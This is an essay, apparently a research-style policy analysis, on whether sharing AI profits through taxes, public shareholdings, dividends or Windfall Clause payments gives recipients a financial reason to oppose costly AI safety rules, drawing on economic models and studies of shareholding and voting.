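# Sharing the profits of AI, and whether those who share them resist costly safety rules

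## What does it mean to share the benefits of AI, and why might it weaken safety rules?

Benefit-sharing is any arrangement that passes part of the gains from artificial intelligence to people or states who would not otherwise receive them. For example, a government might tax AI companies and give the money to its citizens, or a company might charge less for its chatbot in Kenya than in Canada. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, and their owners will probably keep most of the profit unless someone acts to spread it.

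One objection to sharing AI profits widely is that it could give the recipients a reason to oppose safety rules. Some rules that would make AI safer would also make it less profitable, such as a compulsory testing period before a company may release a new model. When profits fall, people who draw income from them lose some of that income. If the recipients are voters, legislators or whole governments, their opposition could matter a good deal.

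Research on benefit-sharing has mostly concerned sharing between countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define it as an effort to widen and speed up international access to what AI produces. They find three motives behind the calls for it: growth in poorer countries, those countries' wish to control their own technology, and diplomacy by the states that lead in AI. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out that "sharing" can be a euphemism for dependency. They also limit benefit-sharing to benefits that somebody decides to hand over, which excludes those that spread through ordinary trade.

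### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options for sharing by stage of production. The first stage covers the resources needed to build AI: computing power, data, skilled staff and knowledge of how to train a model. For instance, several governments could pool computing power, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN.

Another way to share the benefits of AI is to widen access to finished systems. Governments can subsidise access, companies can charge less in poor countries, and developers can publish models for anyone to download. Price is a barrier. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average income per head in low-income countries.

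Another way to share the benefits of AI is to distribute money. Companies can pay it out themselves, or a public body can collect it and pass it on. A state might tax AI profits and raise its foreign aid, or several states might set up a global fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Money is the most flexible of the three forms because recipients can spend it on anything. It is also the form that raises the objection that those who share AI profits may resist costly safety rules.

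### Which forms create a stake

A stake is a claim whose value rises and falls with AI profits, and a stakeholder is whoever holds one. Many ways of sharing benefits create no stake. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other countries, Justen (2024) briefly notes that monetary aid could be an absolute amount or a percentage of the profits of some AI-driven index. This choice is central here because it determines whether the recipient has a stake. A state that receives 2% of AI companies' profits has a financial interest in how they fare, while one that receives $1 billion a year whatever happens does not.

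| Arrangement | What the recipient's gain depends on | Stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual grant | The terms of the agreement | No |
| Chips, data or training | What the recipient does with them | No |
| Cheap or free access to a model | The model staying available | No |
| Tax on AI profits | Profits | Yes |
| Tax on the energy or text that AI systems process | How much people use AI | Yes, through sales |
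| Revenue share (a fixed percentage of sales) | Sales | Yes |
| Shares, or dividends from a fund that owns them | Present and expected profits | Yes |
| Windfall Clause payment | Profits above the threshold | Yes, once the threshold is in reach |

Some of these entries need qualifying. The recipient of a fixed grant has something to lose if a company funds the grant and a rule threatens to bankrupt that company. Cheap access gives users no claim on profits, and they may well prefer that the company earn less and charge less. But people waiting to use a new model lose something when a rule holds it back, so they can have a motive to oppose the rule without holding any stake. A Windfall Clause claim is like a lottery ticket while profits are far below the threshold. On the podcast *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), Manning remarked that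 payments on a useful scale assume that one developer, or very few, will capture most of the profit. Recipients would then depend on those firms staying dominant.

Taxing AI companies also gives a government an incentive to resist costly safety rules, although critics of public shareholding tend to recommend taxes as the safe alternative. Sanders and Schneier (2026) do so in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good. But We Think This Is Better* (this is Nathan Sanders, not the senator whose plan they criticise). A government that taxes profits at 21% loses 21 cents of every dollar of profit that a safety rule removes, about what it would lose as the owner of 21% of the company. *The Shareholder's Brake* (2026), a newsletter from Scenarica Intelligence, argues that a state wants a company it taxes to earn and a company it owns to grow, but that distinction seems too neat. The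 loss is more visible to an owner, because a share price reflects all expected future profits today and somebody at the fund has the job of raising it, whereas lost tax is spread across a general budget over several years. Taxation may therefore weaken the incentive by making the loss harder to notice, but it doesn't remove it.

It also matters who holds the claim to the profits. Fortune (2026) reports that when the US government owns shares, the income goes back to the government with no use defined in advance. The Treasury is then the stakeholder, and citizens hold nothing until a law pays them a share. For citizens, a basic income, which a legislature can set at any level, differs from what Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, calls "a stake instead of an income".

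Dennis and colleagues see the link to profits as an advantage. They argue that a fund that owns AI shares would work as insurance, because it would gain value as AI companies do, and so presumably just when AI disrupts the economy most. That is a good reason to want such a fund, but it depends on the same link to profits that makes the fund's beneficiaries stakeholders.

### The argument in five premises

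The full argument runs as follows.

1. The arrangement gives its recipient income that rises with AI profits.
2. Some effective safety rules lower those profits.
3. Recipients count that loss when they decide which rules to support.
4. Recipients have influence over the rules.
5. In the recipients' own reckoning, the harm that a rule prevents does not outweigh the income it costs them.

If all five hold, the arrangement makes some effective safety rules less likely to pass, or less likely to survive enforcement.

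Suppose an AI company makes $50 billion a year in profit and pays 2% of it, $1 billion, to a government that is voting on an international safety agreement. The agreement would delay each new model by six months for testing, which would cut the company's profits by a tenth and the government's income by $100 million a year. The government expects the testing to prevent $60 million a year in damage from cyberattacks. Going by money alone, it would vote for the agreement if it had no share of the profits, but with the share it votes against, because it would lose $40 million a year more than it saved.

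Now change one thing at a time. Pay the government a flat $1 billion, and it loses nothing by voting yes. Suppose that tested models sell so much better that the delay pays for itself: again there is no loss. Perhaps the ministers who negotiate never look at what the finance ministry collects, in which case the loss is real and nobody acts on it. Take away the government's vote and every other form of influence, and it can object as much as it likes. Or let the expected damage be $150 million instead of $60 million, and it votes yes and absorbs the cost. Each change on its own is enough to break the argument. (The government might still vote no for some other reason, such as fear of a rival state, but the payments would not be to blame.)

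The first premise is easy to satisfy, but its importance is easy to overrate. A reply in a June 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, calls the whole argument very weak, partly because the economy already depends on AI companies doing well. This objection has some merit. The United States already has a stake in these companies because it taxes them, so only the additional stake created by a public shareholding counts against the shareholding. The objection is much weaker for a country with no AI industry, which has no stake until it begins to receive a percentage of the profits.

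There is some formal work on the second premise. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the supplier invests somewhat in safety for profit alone. Audits and fines increase safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. A stakeholder therefore has reason to oppose only the safety measures that go beyond what customers will pay for, and would probably favour subsidies over fines. The paper assumes that all the customer firms are alike, so it is better evidence that both kinds of measure exist than of how common each is.

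According to the forum reply, even a pause in development probably would not hurt the companies financially, because training ever larger models is what keeps them from making a profit. The effect on those who share the profits depends on the form of their stake. A government that taxes this year's profits might gain from a pause, but a shareholder probably would not, because investors price these companies on what they expect future models to earn.

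In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan makes the case for the third premise as it applies to ordinary people. He argues that a public fund would teach Americans to think as investors, and that investors put profits ahead of lost jobs or runaway machines. He regards the financial tie as an illusion, because the government could tax the companies or simply appropriate the money, but he worries that people would believe in it. If he is right, the size of the payment matters less than the feeling of ownership, and even a trivial dividend could shift opinion. His only evidence for this is a remark about how union pension trustees behave. A commenter in the forum thread guesses the opposite, that people will go on hating AI even if they make money from it.

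Influence, the fourth premise, covers more than writing laws. A regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the government has invested in, as the Cato Institute (2026) warned in June, and an essay in Tech Policy Press extends the worry to investigations, product liability and competition cases. A stake can also give the government influence over the company. Shares usually carry votes, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies partly so that it can block harmful decisions from inside. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (2026) quotes a former Federal Trade Commission official who thinks government stakes could give leverage to a president who wants to regulate AI seriously. This does not refute the premise, but it does mean that the effect of a stake depends partly on whether it carries votes.

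Whether the fifth premise holds depends largely on who is harmed and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many harms from AI as falling on third parties, and says that companies have less reason to prevent damage that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Anyone who shares the companies' profits also has less reason to prevent such damage. A treasury that receives its share every quarter, while the damage falls on foreigners or comes in the next decade, would easily meet the premise, but a population that expects to suffer the damage itself may not.

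### Three different problems

Benefit-sharing can raise the risks from AI in other ways, which need different remedies. The most familiar is misuse. If more people can run a powerful model, more can use it to design a weapon or spy on a population. This risk arises from sharing resources and access. Dennis and colleagues suggest monitoring how recipients use shared computing power, or letting them use a model remotely without giving them a copy. Neither measure changes the incentives of a government that receives money.

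Sharing AI technology may also weaken safety by increasing competition. Shared chips and know-how can bring new developers to the frontier, and developers under pressure from rivals may cut short their safety tests. With this help, a state that had given up on catching the leader may also decide that the race is worth joining. Sharing profits can have the opposite effect, since a country that expects a share of the winner's profits has less to fear from losing. But that share may also give the country a reason to resist safety rules that would reduce those profits.

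Justen describes a further problem of "perverse incentives". If states believe that the United States will pay them to slow their AI programmes, they may speed those programmes up to have something to sell. This would happen before any agreement exists, whereas a stake in AI profits changes behaviour after the payments begin. Paying a fixed sum instead of a share would leave recipients indifferent to AI profits, but a fixed sum for stopping would still reward states for having a programme to stop.

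The 2025 report lists five challenges for benefit-sharing. Markets may spread the benefits anyway; the governments and companies that would have to pay may refuse; sharing may increase the risks from misuse and competition; rivalry between states may limit what they will share; and powerful states may use the benefits to coerce weaker ones. The list does not include the possibility that recipients will resist safety rules that could reduce their benefits. Coercion is the closest of the five because it also arises from dependence on the benefits, but recipients can oppose a safety rule without anyone threatening them.

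The omission is understandable in a report about international sharing. Its typical recipient is a poor country with little say over how Washington or Beijing regulates AI, so the fourth premise mostly fails. That changed in 2026, when the proposed recipient became the US government. The Office of Senator Sanders set out a one-time 50% tax payable in stock (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), and in July Axios reported on talks about a government stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Most published statements of the objection date from those months. Sanders and Schneier wrote in June that public ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulation, and that the managers of a fund holding shares in the chipmaker Nvidia would support chip sales as strongly as any private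 investor. They cite Norway, where they say oil wealth has held back climate policy, while the forum reply cites Norway as proof that it has not.

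## When does a stake give its holder a reason to oppose a safety rule?

In a simple model, we can compare the income a stakeholder loses to a safety rule with the harm the rule spares them. The model is only an illustration and its numbers are invented, but economists have published a model of pollution with the same structure.

### A simple model

Suppose that a rule costs AI companies C in profits and prevents expected harm H, which is the size of the damage times its probability. A stakeholder receives a fraction s of AI profits (its profit share) and would bear a fraction h of the harm (its harm share). If it looks only to its own interest, it backs the rule when

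h × H > s × C

The world as a whole gains when H is greater than C.

If a safety rule costs AI companies 100 and prevents harm of 150, a country that would bear 4% of the harm is spared 6. The country therefore has a reason to oppose the rule only if it receives more than 6% of AI profits. With a 3% share, it would lose 3 and vote for the rule. If its share were 10%, it would lose 10 and vote against the rule, although the world would gain 50.

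More generally, a stakeholder with a share s of the profits and a share h of the harm wants a rule to prevent at least s/h dollars of harm for every dollar of profit lost. When the two shares are equal, the threshold is one dollar, and the stakeholder's interest matches everyone else's. A country with 10% of the profits and 4% of the harm wants $2.50, so it rejects many rules worth having. A country with 1% of the profits and 4% of the harm needs only 25 cents, so it would vote for a rule that costs nearly four times what it saves. With no share of the profits, the same country would back any rule that reduced its own harm, however much profit others lost. Increasing this country's profit share therefore brings its interest closer to everyone else's until the share reaches 4%, and moves it further away after that.

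People who oppose a rule to protect their dividends are therefore right to oppose it, even if their motive is selfish, when the rule costs more than the harm it prevents. Their opposition is harmful only if the rule is worth its cost and their stake leads them to reject it anyway. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of H from someone without the same interest.

In *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025) derive the same condition for a company that could pay to clean up its pollution. Everyone in a society of N people benefits equally from the clean-up, while the owners pay for it in proportion to their shares. An owner with exactly 1/N of the company wants what an impartial planner would want. Smaller owners favour some clean-ups that cost more than they are worth, and larger owners oppose some that are worth the cost.

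They point out that the society includes everyone the pollution reaches. A few thousand local owners may be a good part of a town that breathes a factory's soot, but even ten thousand are a negligible part of the world population that carbon dioxide affects. Many of the harms that people fear most from AI are also global, so equal ownership within one country does little to align that country's interests with the rest of the world's. If the American public owned half of the AI companies equally, the owners would still be only about 4% of the world's population. For a danger that threatens everyone equally, they would want a safety rule to prevent $12.50 of harm for each dollar of profit it cost.

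Ownership also affects what a company does when no law applies. Kwok and colleagues assume that votes follow shares, so the owner in the middle of the vote decides. In one of their examples, the largest of six owners gives away 6% of the company. If it goes to an owner with 7%, the deciding owner's share falls from 20% to 15% and the company cleans up more. If it goes to the owner with 20%, the deciding owner's share rises to 26% and the company cleans up less. Giving shares to people who had none never makes the company dirtier.

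Giving the public voting shares in AI companies might therefore make the companies more careful, since votes would pass to people with little profit to lose. But owning shares would also make those people a little less keen on regulation when they voted as citizens. Dottling, Levit and colleagues find in *Voting on Public Goods* that in an economy without frictions, the political system fully offsets whatever shareholders do. In that case, only the effect on how people vote as citizens would matter. Real legislatures are slower and clumsier, which leaves shareholders some room to make up for weak laws.

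### The stake that governments already have

Desai, Dyck and Zingales call the state "de facto the largest minority shareholder" in almost all corporations because of its claim to tax. Buying shares increases the state's claim on profits by less than the percentage bought. With a 21% tax, shareholders keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit, so a 5% shareholding entitles the government to about 4 more cents and raises its total claim from 21% to about 25%. A 50% shareholding would raise it to about 60%.

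The effect on the government's judgement depends on its harm share. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world's output and about 4% of its people, so its harm share might be near 25% for damage proportional to wealth, such as that from cyberattacks on banks, and near 4% for damage proportional to population, such as that from a pandemic.

| Government's stake | Claim on profits | Harm a rule must prevent per $1 of lost profit, at a 25% harm share | The same, at a 4% harm share |
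|---|---|---|---|
| 21% tax only | 21% | $0.84 | $5.25 |
| Tax and 5% of the shares | 25% | $1.00 | $6.24 |
| Tax and 50% of the shares | 60% | $2.42 | $15.13 |

On these figures, a 5% shareholding changes little. Anyone who expects it to corrupt regulation has to explain why the 21% tax hasn't already done so, or argue that it has. But owning half of the companies nearly triples the harm that a rule must prevent to win the government's support. The table assumes that the government counts every loss to its citizens as its own. A finance ministry that counted only losses to its budget would have a much lower harm share.

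The headline tax rate can overstate the stake a government already has in a company's profits. Chaim (2023) reports that almost forty large American companies in the S&P 500 paid no federal income tax from 2018 to 2020, although all of them made a profit in each of those years. If an AI company also paid no tax, a 5% shareholding would raise the government's claim on its profits from nothing to 5%, a more noticeable change than the rise from 21% to 25% if the company paid the full rate.

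A dollar from shares may also influence a government more than a dollar from tax, because a falling share price is easy to see and because the government may promise the income before it arrives. If citizens expect a yearly dividend, a rule that lowers profits forces the government to disappoint them or find the money elsewhere.

The concentration of the stake is probably more important. A profits tax applies to nearly every company in the country, including those that unsafe AI would harm. If a safety rule prevents an attack on a bank, the government loses some tax from the AI developer but keeps some tax from the bank that it would otherwise have lost. If a government owns shares in three AI developers and no banks, its shares gain nothing from the bank's protection to offset what they lose from the rule.

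Even within the AI industry, whether an investor gains from a safety rule can depend on how broad their stake is. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the supplier of a model bears the cost of making it safer, while its business customers get part of the benefit. A moderate compulsory safety level can therefore raise the combined profits of the supplier and its customers while lowering the supplier's own. An investor with shares in all of these companies would back the rule, but one with shares only in the supplier would not. The analysis covers ordinary failures, such as bad advice or abusive language, but not catastrophes.

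### Where the model is too simple

So far, lost profit has been the only cost of a rule, but customers also lose if a rule delays a useful medical model or raises its price. Suppose they lose 80 in the original example. The rule now costs the world 180 and prevents harm of 150, so opposition to it is justified, no matter who opposes it. A country with no shares and few users would still vote for the rule.

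Limited liability, however, can give shareholders a reason to oppose a safety rule, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Consider a company worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. They would oppose a rule that removed the danger at a cost of $20 billion, although the world's expected net gain would be $80 billion. A government that owns shares has the same legal protection, but it would probably have to pay for much of the rescue and rebuilding, so it has more reason than a private investor to back the rule.

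The timing of the harm also matters. If the harm of 150 would come in ten years, and ministers discount the future by 10% a year because they expect to be out of office, they count it as 58. The profit share at which the country starts to oppose the rule then falls from 6% to 2.3%. Owning shares can worsen this imbalance, because the share price reflects distant profits but very little of the distant harm to outsiders.

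Doubt about H need not make any difference to somebody who weighs probabilities calmly, because H is already an expected value. It does leave room for convenient estimates. Suppose that reasonable experts put H anywhere from 50 to 400. A country with 5% of the profits and 4% of the harm should back the rule if H is above 125. A finance minister who would rather keep the income can find an expert who says 100, and believe that expert sincerely. (A safety agency that hopes for a bigger budget may be just as sincere in preferring 400.)

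The model also leaves out rivalry between developers, which can make a rule cost a country more if it adopts the rule alone, and it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. The economist John Roemer relied on a similar assumption when he argued, in an endnote to a 1994 book on market socialism, that households with a larger share of profits would want more pollution. Yunker (2003), in *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads*, rebuilt the argument with more standard assumptions about work, production and the value of income, and the result became much less certain. In Yunker's simplest version, a household's profit share has no effect on how much pollution it wants. A household that owns more capital gains more income from pollution, but because it is richer it also values each extra dollar less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

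In a more general version, Yunker found that the effect of owning more capital depends on how easily companies can substitute pollution for labour. He compared a household that owned 90% of the capital with one that owned 10%. The richer household wanted about 28% more pollution than the poorer one when substitution was easy, and about 21% less when it was hard. Nobody knows which case is closer to AI. But a stake large enough to make its holder rich may also make them more cautious, an effect the model above leaves out.

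### How much catastrophic risk would people accept for faster growth?

The falling value of extra money matters most when the possible harm is death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. He supposes that advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He admits that the risk figure is made up.

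People should go on using the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the AI is worth using until v reaches 10. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. Eventually they should stop.

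How soon people should stop depends on their risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. v then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before people should stop. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction adds up to one in three. If γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

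If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people should never start using the AI, even when γ is 1, because it is worth using only while v is below 5, and v starts at 6. Jones says both 1% and 2% are surely within the range of uncertainty, so a stakeholder who wants to use the AI could easily find a plausible estimate that supports doing so.

AI companies and the public could also disagree because they differ in risk aversion, even if their stakes were the same. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse", which would put them near the one-in-three end of his results.

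Jones also built a fuller model in which the danger comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. It gives the largest risk of extinction that they should accept in return for different benefits:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

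Once γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, but longer life justifies much more. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some danger from an AI that cures it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people now alive, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

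Jones finds that concern for future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because more future lives are in danger, but raises it if AI also makes those lives longer. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who puts substantial weight on the future would give up a large share of consumption to avoid even a nearly negligible long-run risk of extinction.

### People who receive none of the growth

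Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. But if some people's incomes and life expectancy stay as they would have been without AI, they get only the danger, and under his formula they should accept no risk. If they share in the growth, the most risk they should accept rises to 4.9% when γ is 2. If they also benefit from AI's medical advances, it rises to 29%.

Sharing the benefits would therefore make people accept more risk, and within this model they would be right to do so. People without a share have reason to block AI even when its benefits to humanity as a whole outweigh its risks. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) describes a similar problem without extinction. In its main numerical example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the ordinary household's share of it, which leaves the household 25% poorer. If the household cannot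 invest in the private companies that gain, it may rationally oppose AI that is efficient overall. This evidence is weak, because AI agents wrote most of the paper and Chen warns in his preface that the result holds only if one leaves out the risk of extinction.

Owners pose the opposite danger. With γ again at 2, an owner who weighs only their own gain against their own death would accept at most a 7.1% risk of dying, even in return for infinite consumption. But people with no share would face the same risk for no gain, and the owner does not count their deaths.

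Jones notes that poor people would accept larger gambles than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should not use AI at all, but by his formula someone who consumes half as much should use it for about five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. A poor country that opposes a strict safety agreement after receiving a share of AI growth may therefore be acting in its citizens' interests, although its vote would also expose everyone else to the danger. If the promised growth never arrives, its citizens will have taken the risk without benefiting from it.

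For most people in rich countries, though, any likely dividend is small compared with the value of staying alive. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Suppose a citizen receives $1,000 a year from AI profits and a safety rule would cut this by $100. The rule is worth the loss if it lowers the citizen's chance of dying that year by at least one in 100,000.

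People sometimes pay a lot to reduce such risks. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but Covid was already killing people. A citizen who doubts that AI is dangerous may still prefer the $100. A finance ministry that counts the dividend but not the lives saved has a reason to oppose the rule even if every citizen would gain from it.

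## Do citizens and legislators who receive a share become less willing to regulate?

Few voters would do the sum in the last example, setting $100 of lost dividends against a slightly lower chance of dying. To find out whether a share of the profits turns people against regulation, researchers have to study people who own one. Simply comparing shareholders with everyone else can mislead. Margalit and Shayo (2017), in *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, cite a survey in which 66% of investors wanted a lower tax on capital gains, against 46% of other people. Owning shares may have caused the difference, but people who like markets are also more likely to buy shares. In Finland a moderate left-wing voter is 17–20% less likely to own shares than a moderate right-wing voter, even after allowing for income, wealth and education, as Kaustia and Torstila (2011) found in *Stock market aversion?*

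A fair test needs people who came to own shares for reasons unrelated to their politics. In two experiments, researchers gave people shares at random, and a third study uses an accident of Finnish company law.

### What happened when people received shares

In 2016 Margalit and Shayo gave 1,560 people in England £50 each to invest in the shares of three companies. Every weekend for six weeks, the participants decided how to divide the money. Another 311 people did the same with imaginary money, and 312 invested real money in assets whose value followed the ratings of American baseball teams. A control group of 520 only answered surveys. About 60% of the participants had never invested in the stock market.

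On questions about fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success, people who invested real money in shares moved to the right by 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. The shift was small and statistically insignificant among those who invested in baseball teams or used imaginary money. Most of the overall effect remained a year later, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*.

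The experiment also measured views on four regulatory proposals: a higher tax on stock market gains, limits on pay in finance, tougher rules on tax avoidance, and a tax on financial transactions. People who had held real shares moved against these by 17–21% of the gap between the parties. The estimate in the 2017 draft is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to more than a third of the gap. The proposals are also very different from safety rules. Most would take money from investors or financiers, and none would prevent an accident, so someone who opposes them might well still support safety testing.

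Participants' financial self-interest can't explain much of the change. If someone made £10 on the shares, a 10-point rise in the tax on gains would have cost them £1, if they owed it at all. The change also didn't depend much on whether their investments had gone up or down. Margalit and Shayo think following the market made people more familiar with it and more confident that ordinary people could invest successfully.

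The clearest effect concerned national insurance, the contributions that pay for British state pensions. After the experiment, 31.7% of the people with real shares wanted to let workers invest some of their contributions in the stock market, compared with 24.2% of the control group. About a third of both groups had wanted this at the start. The Brexit referendum unsettled the markets midway through the experiment, and support dropped much further among people without shares. Owning shares therefore seems to have kept people from losing faith in the market rather than won them over to it. If the same holds for AI, a public that owned AI shares might be slower to turn against the industry after an accident, when a legislature would be most likely to pass a safety rule.

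In Israel, by contrast, being offered financial assets moved voters to the left. Before the March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, offered 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters shares, or vouchers to buy them, worth about $50 or $100. Most of the assets were Israeli or Palestinian. A control group of 309 voters received nothing. Participants could trade once a week, and they answered questions about politics in separate surveys, which almost none of them connected with the trading. The main difference between Israel's left and right is over peace with the Palestinians, and the left is more willing to negotiate. The left won 30.9% of the votes in the group offered assets, compared with 24.8% in the control group. The right won 31.2% in the group offered assets, compared with 35.8% in the control group.

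Peace talks tend to raise share prices, so these voters might have been backing their own investments. To check, Jha and Shayo closed out the holdings of a third of the group just before the election. Those people moved at least as far to the left as those who still held assets. A $50 stake also had almost as much effect as a $100 one. Jha and Shayo argue that trading drew people's attention to what conflict costs the whole economy. Greater attention to the economy and higher hopes of what peace would do for it account for about 30% of the rise in support for peace initiatives.

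Jha and Shayo asked about income inequality, privatisation, help for the poor and a cut in capital gains tax, but not about safety regulation. Overall, participants' views on these issues barely changed. The study found no clear change even on capital gains tax, where a shareholder's interest is most obvious.

I find the Israeli result harder to reconcile with the objection to profit-sharing, because the new investors became more willing to concede something they valued to reduce a danger.

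The parallel with AI is loose, because peace was expected to raise share prices, while a costly safety rule would lower the share prices of AI companies. But someone who owns a broad fund and fears that an AI disaster would bring down the whole market might reason much as these voters did.

The Finnish study covers far more people. Until the late 1990s, Finns who wanted a landline had to buy a certificate in their local customer-owned telephone company. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 companies converted to ordinary listed companies and replaced the certificates with shares, giving about 120,000 people their first listed shares. Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013), in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, compared voting in these areas with voting elsewhere, before and after the change. On their most cautious estimate, the conversions raised the vote of the main right-of-centre party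 by about one percentage point in an average area. The published version gives 1.7 to 2.7 points.

These people owned the same business as before, and a one-point tax cut would have brought them only about 60 cents more a year than under the old arrangement. Kaustia and colleagues therefore suspect that owning listed shares changed what voters paid attention to. Only three companies converted, so something else that happened in those regions may have contributed, although the result holds when they are compared with places that had voted similarly beforehand. Vote shares also don't measure what the new shareholders thought of any particular rule.

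| Study | What people received | Main result | Views on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and Shayo | £50 to invest for six weeks | Shift to the right on economic values | Less support for financial taxes and rules, imprecisely measured |
| Jha and Shayo | Assets worth $50 or $100 for up to seven weeks | Shift to the left and towards peace talks | Not measured, apart from a few economic policies that barely moved |
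| Kaustia and colleagues | Listed shares in place of telephone certificates | More votes for the main right-of-centre party | Not measured |

In all three studies a small stake changed people's politics, and the money was too small to explain the change. That gives some support to Hamilton Nolan's worry that a feeling of ownership could matter more than the size of the payment. However, the two experiments made people act as investors. Participants in England lost 10% of their portfolio for each week they failed to log in. A citizen whose government owns AI shares on their behalf has nothing to decide and may never look at the price. Margalit and Shayo quote the conservative writer Ramesh Ponnuru, who observed in 2004 that owners of individual shares were more conservative than people who held only a retirement account. These people chose their investments, so the two groups may have differed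 already, but the comparison fits the idea that a passive stake has a weaker effect.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has made passive payments for much longer. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that invests oil revenue and now holds $91 billion (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Several people who want to share the profits of AI use Alaska as their model.

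Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend varies a great deal from year to year. Residents received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) put the 2025 dividend at $1,000 each for more than 600,000 people. That was the smallest in the state's history after inflation, KMXT reported, and the governor had proposed about $3,900. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

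Since 2017 the Legislature has set the amount of the dividend in its budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The dividend is not a fixed percentage of oil profits. Oil revenue still has some effect, and lawmakers used a surplus of it to increase the 2024 payment. The fund also pays for 50–60% of the state's operations, so when oil revenue falls, the dividend competes with schools and health care for the same money. But an Alaskan's stake in this year's oil production is much weaker than a shareholder's stake in an oil company.

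Someone who cared only about Alaska's oil dividend would want the state to tax oil companies heavily, since it collects the money, and to allow as much drilling as possible. Opposition to oil taxes would therefore be poor evidence that the dividend had made people loyal to the industry. Support for drilling would be better evidence, but oil also provides jobs and pays for public services, so people might support drilling even without a dividend.

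Every eligible resident receives the same amount, which makes it hard to find a comparison group inside the state. Researchers could instead compare families of different sizes as the dividend changes. A family of five received $16,420 in 2022 and $5,000 in 2025, while a person living alone received $3,284 and $1,000. If the dividend drives support for drilling, the large family's views should have changed more.

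Alaskan politicians behave as if voters notice the payment. Since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). But a legislature can please recipients without changing oil policy. In 2025, for example, one option for funding a larger 2026 dividend was to spend from the state's budget reserve. Similarly, if a safety rule reduced an AI dividend, citizens might demand that the government make up the difference rather than weaken the rule.

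How the government collects the money would also affect which rules could reduce the dividend. In a column for Bloomberg Tax, Leahey proposes an AI version of Alaska's fund, financed by a tax on each model based on its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. A safety rule that limited the size of models would then reduce the fund's income, even if smaller models were just as profitable.

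### Shale gas and votes in Congress

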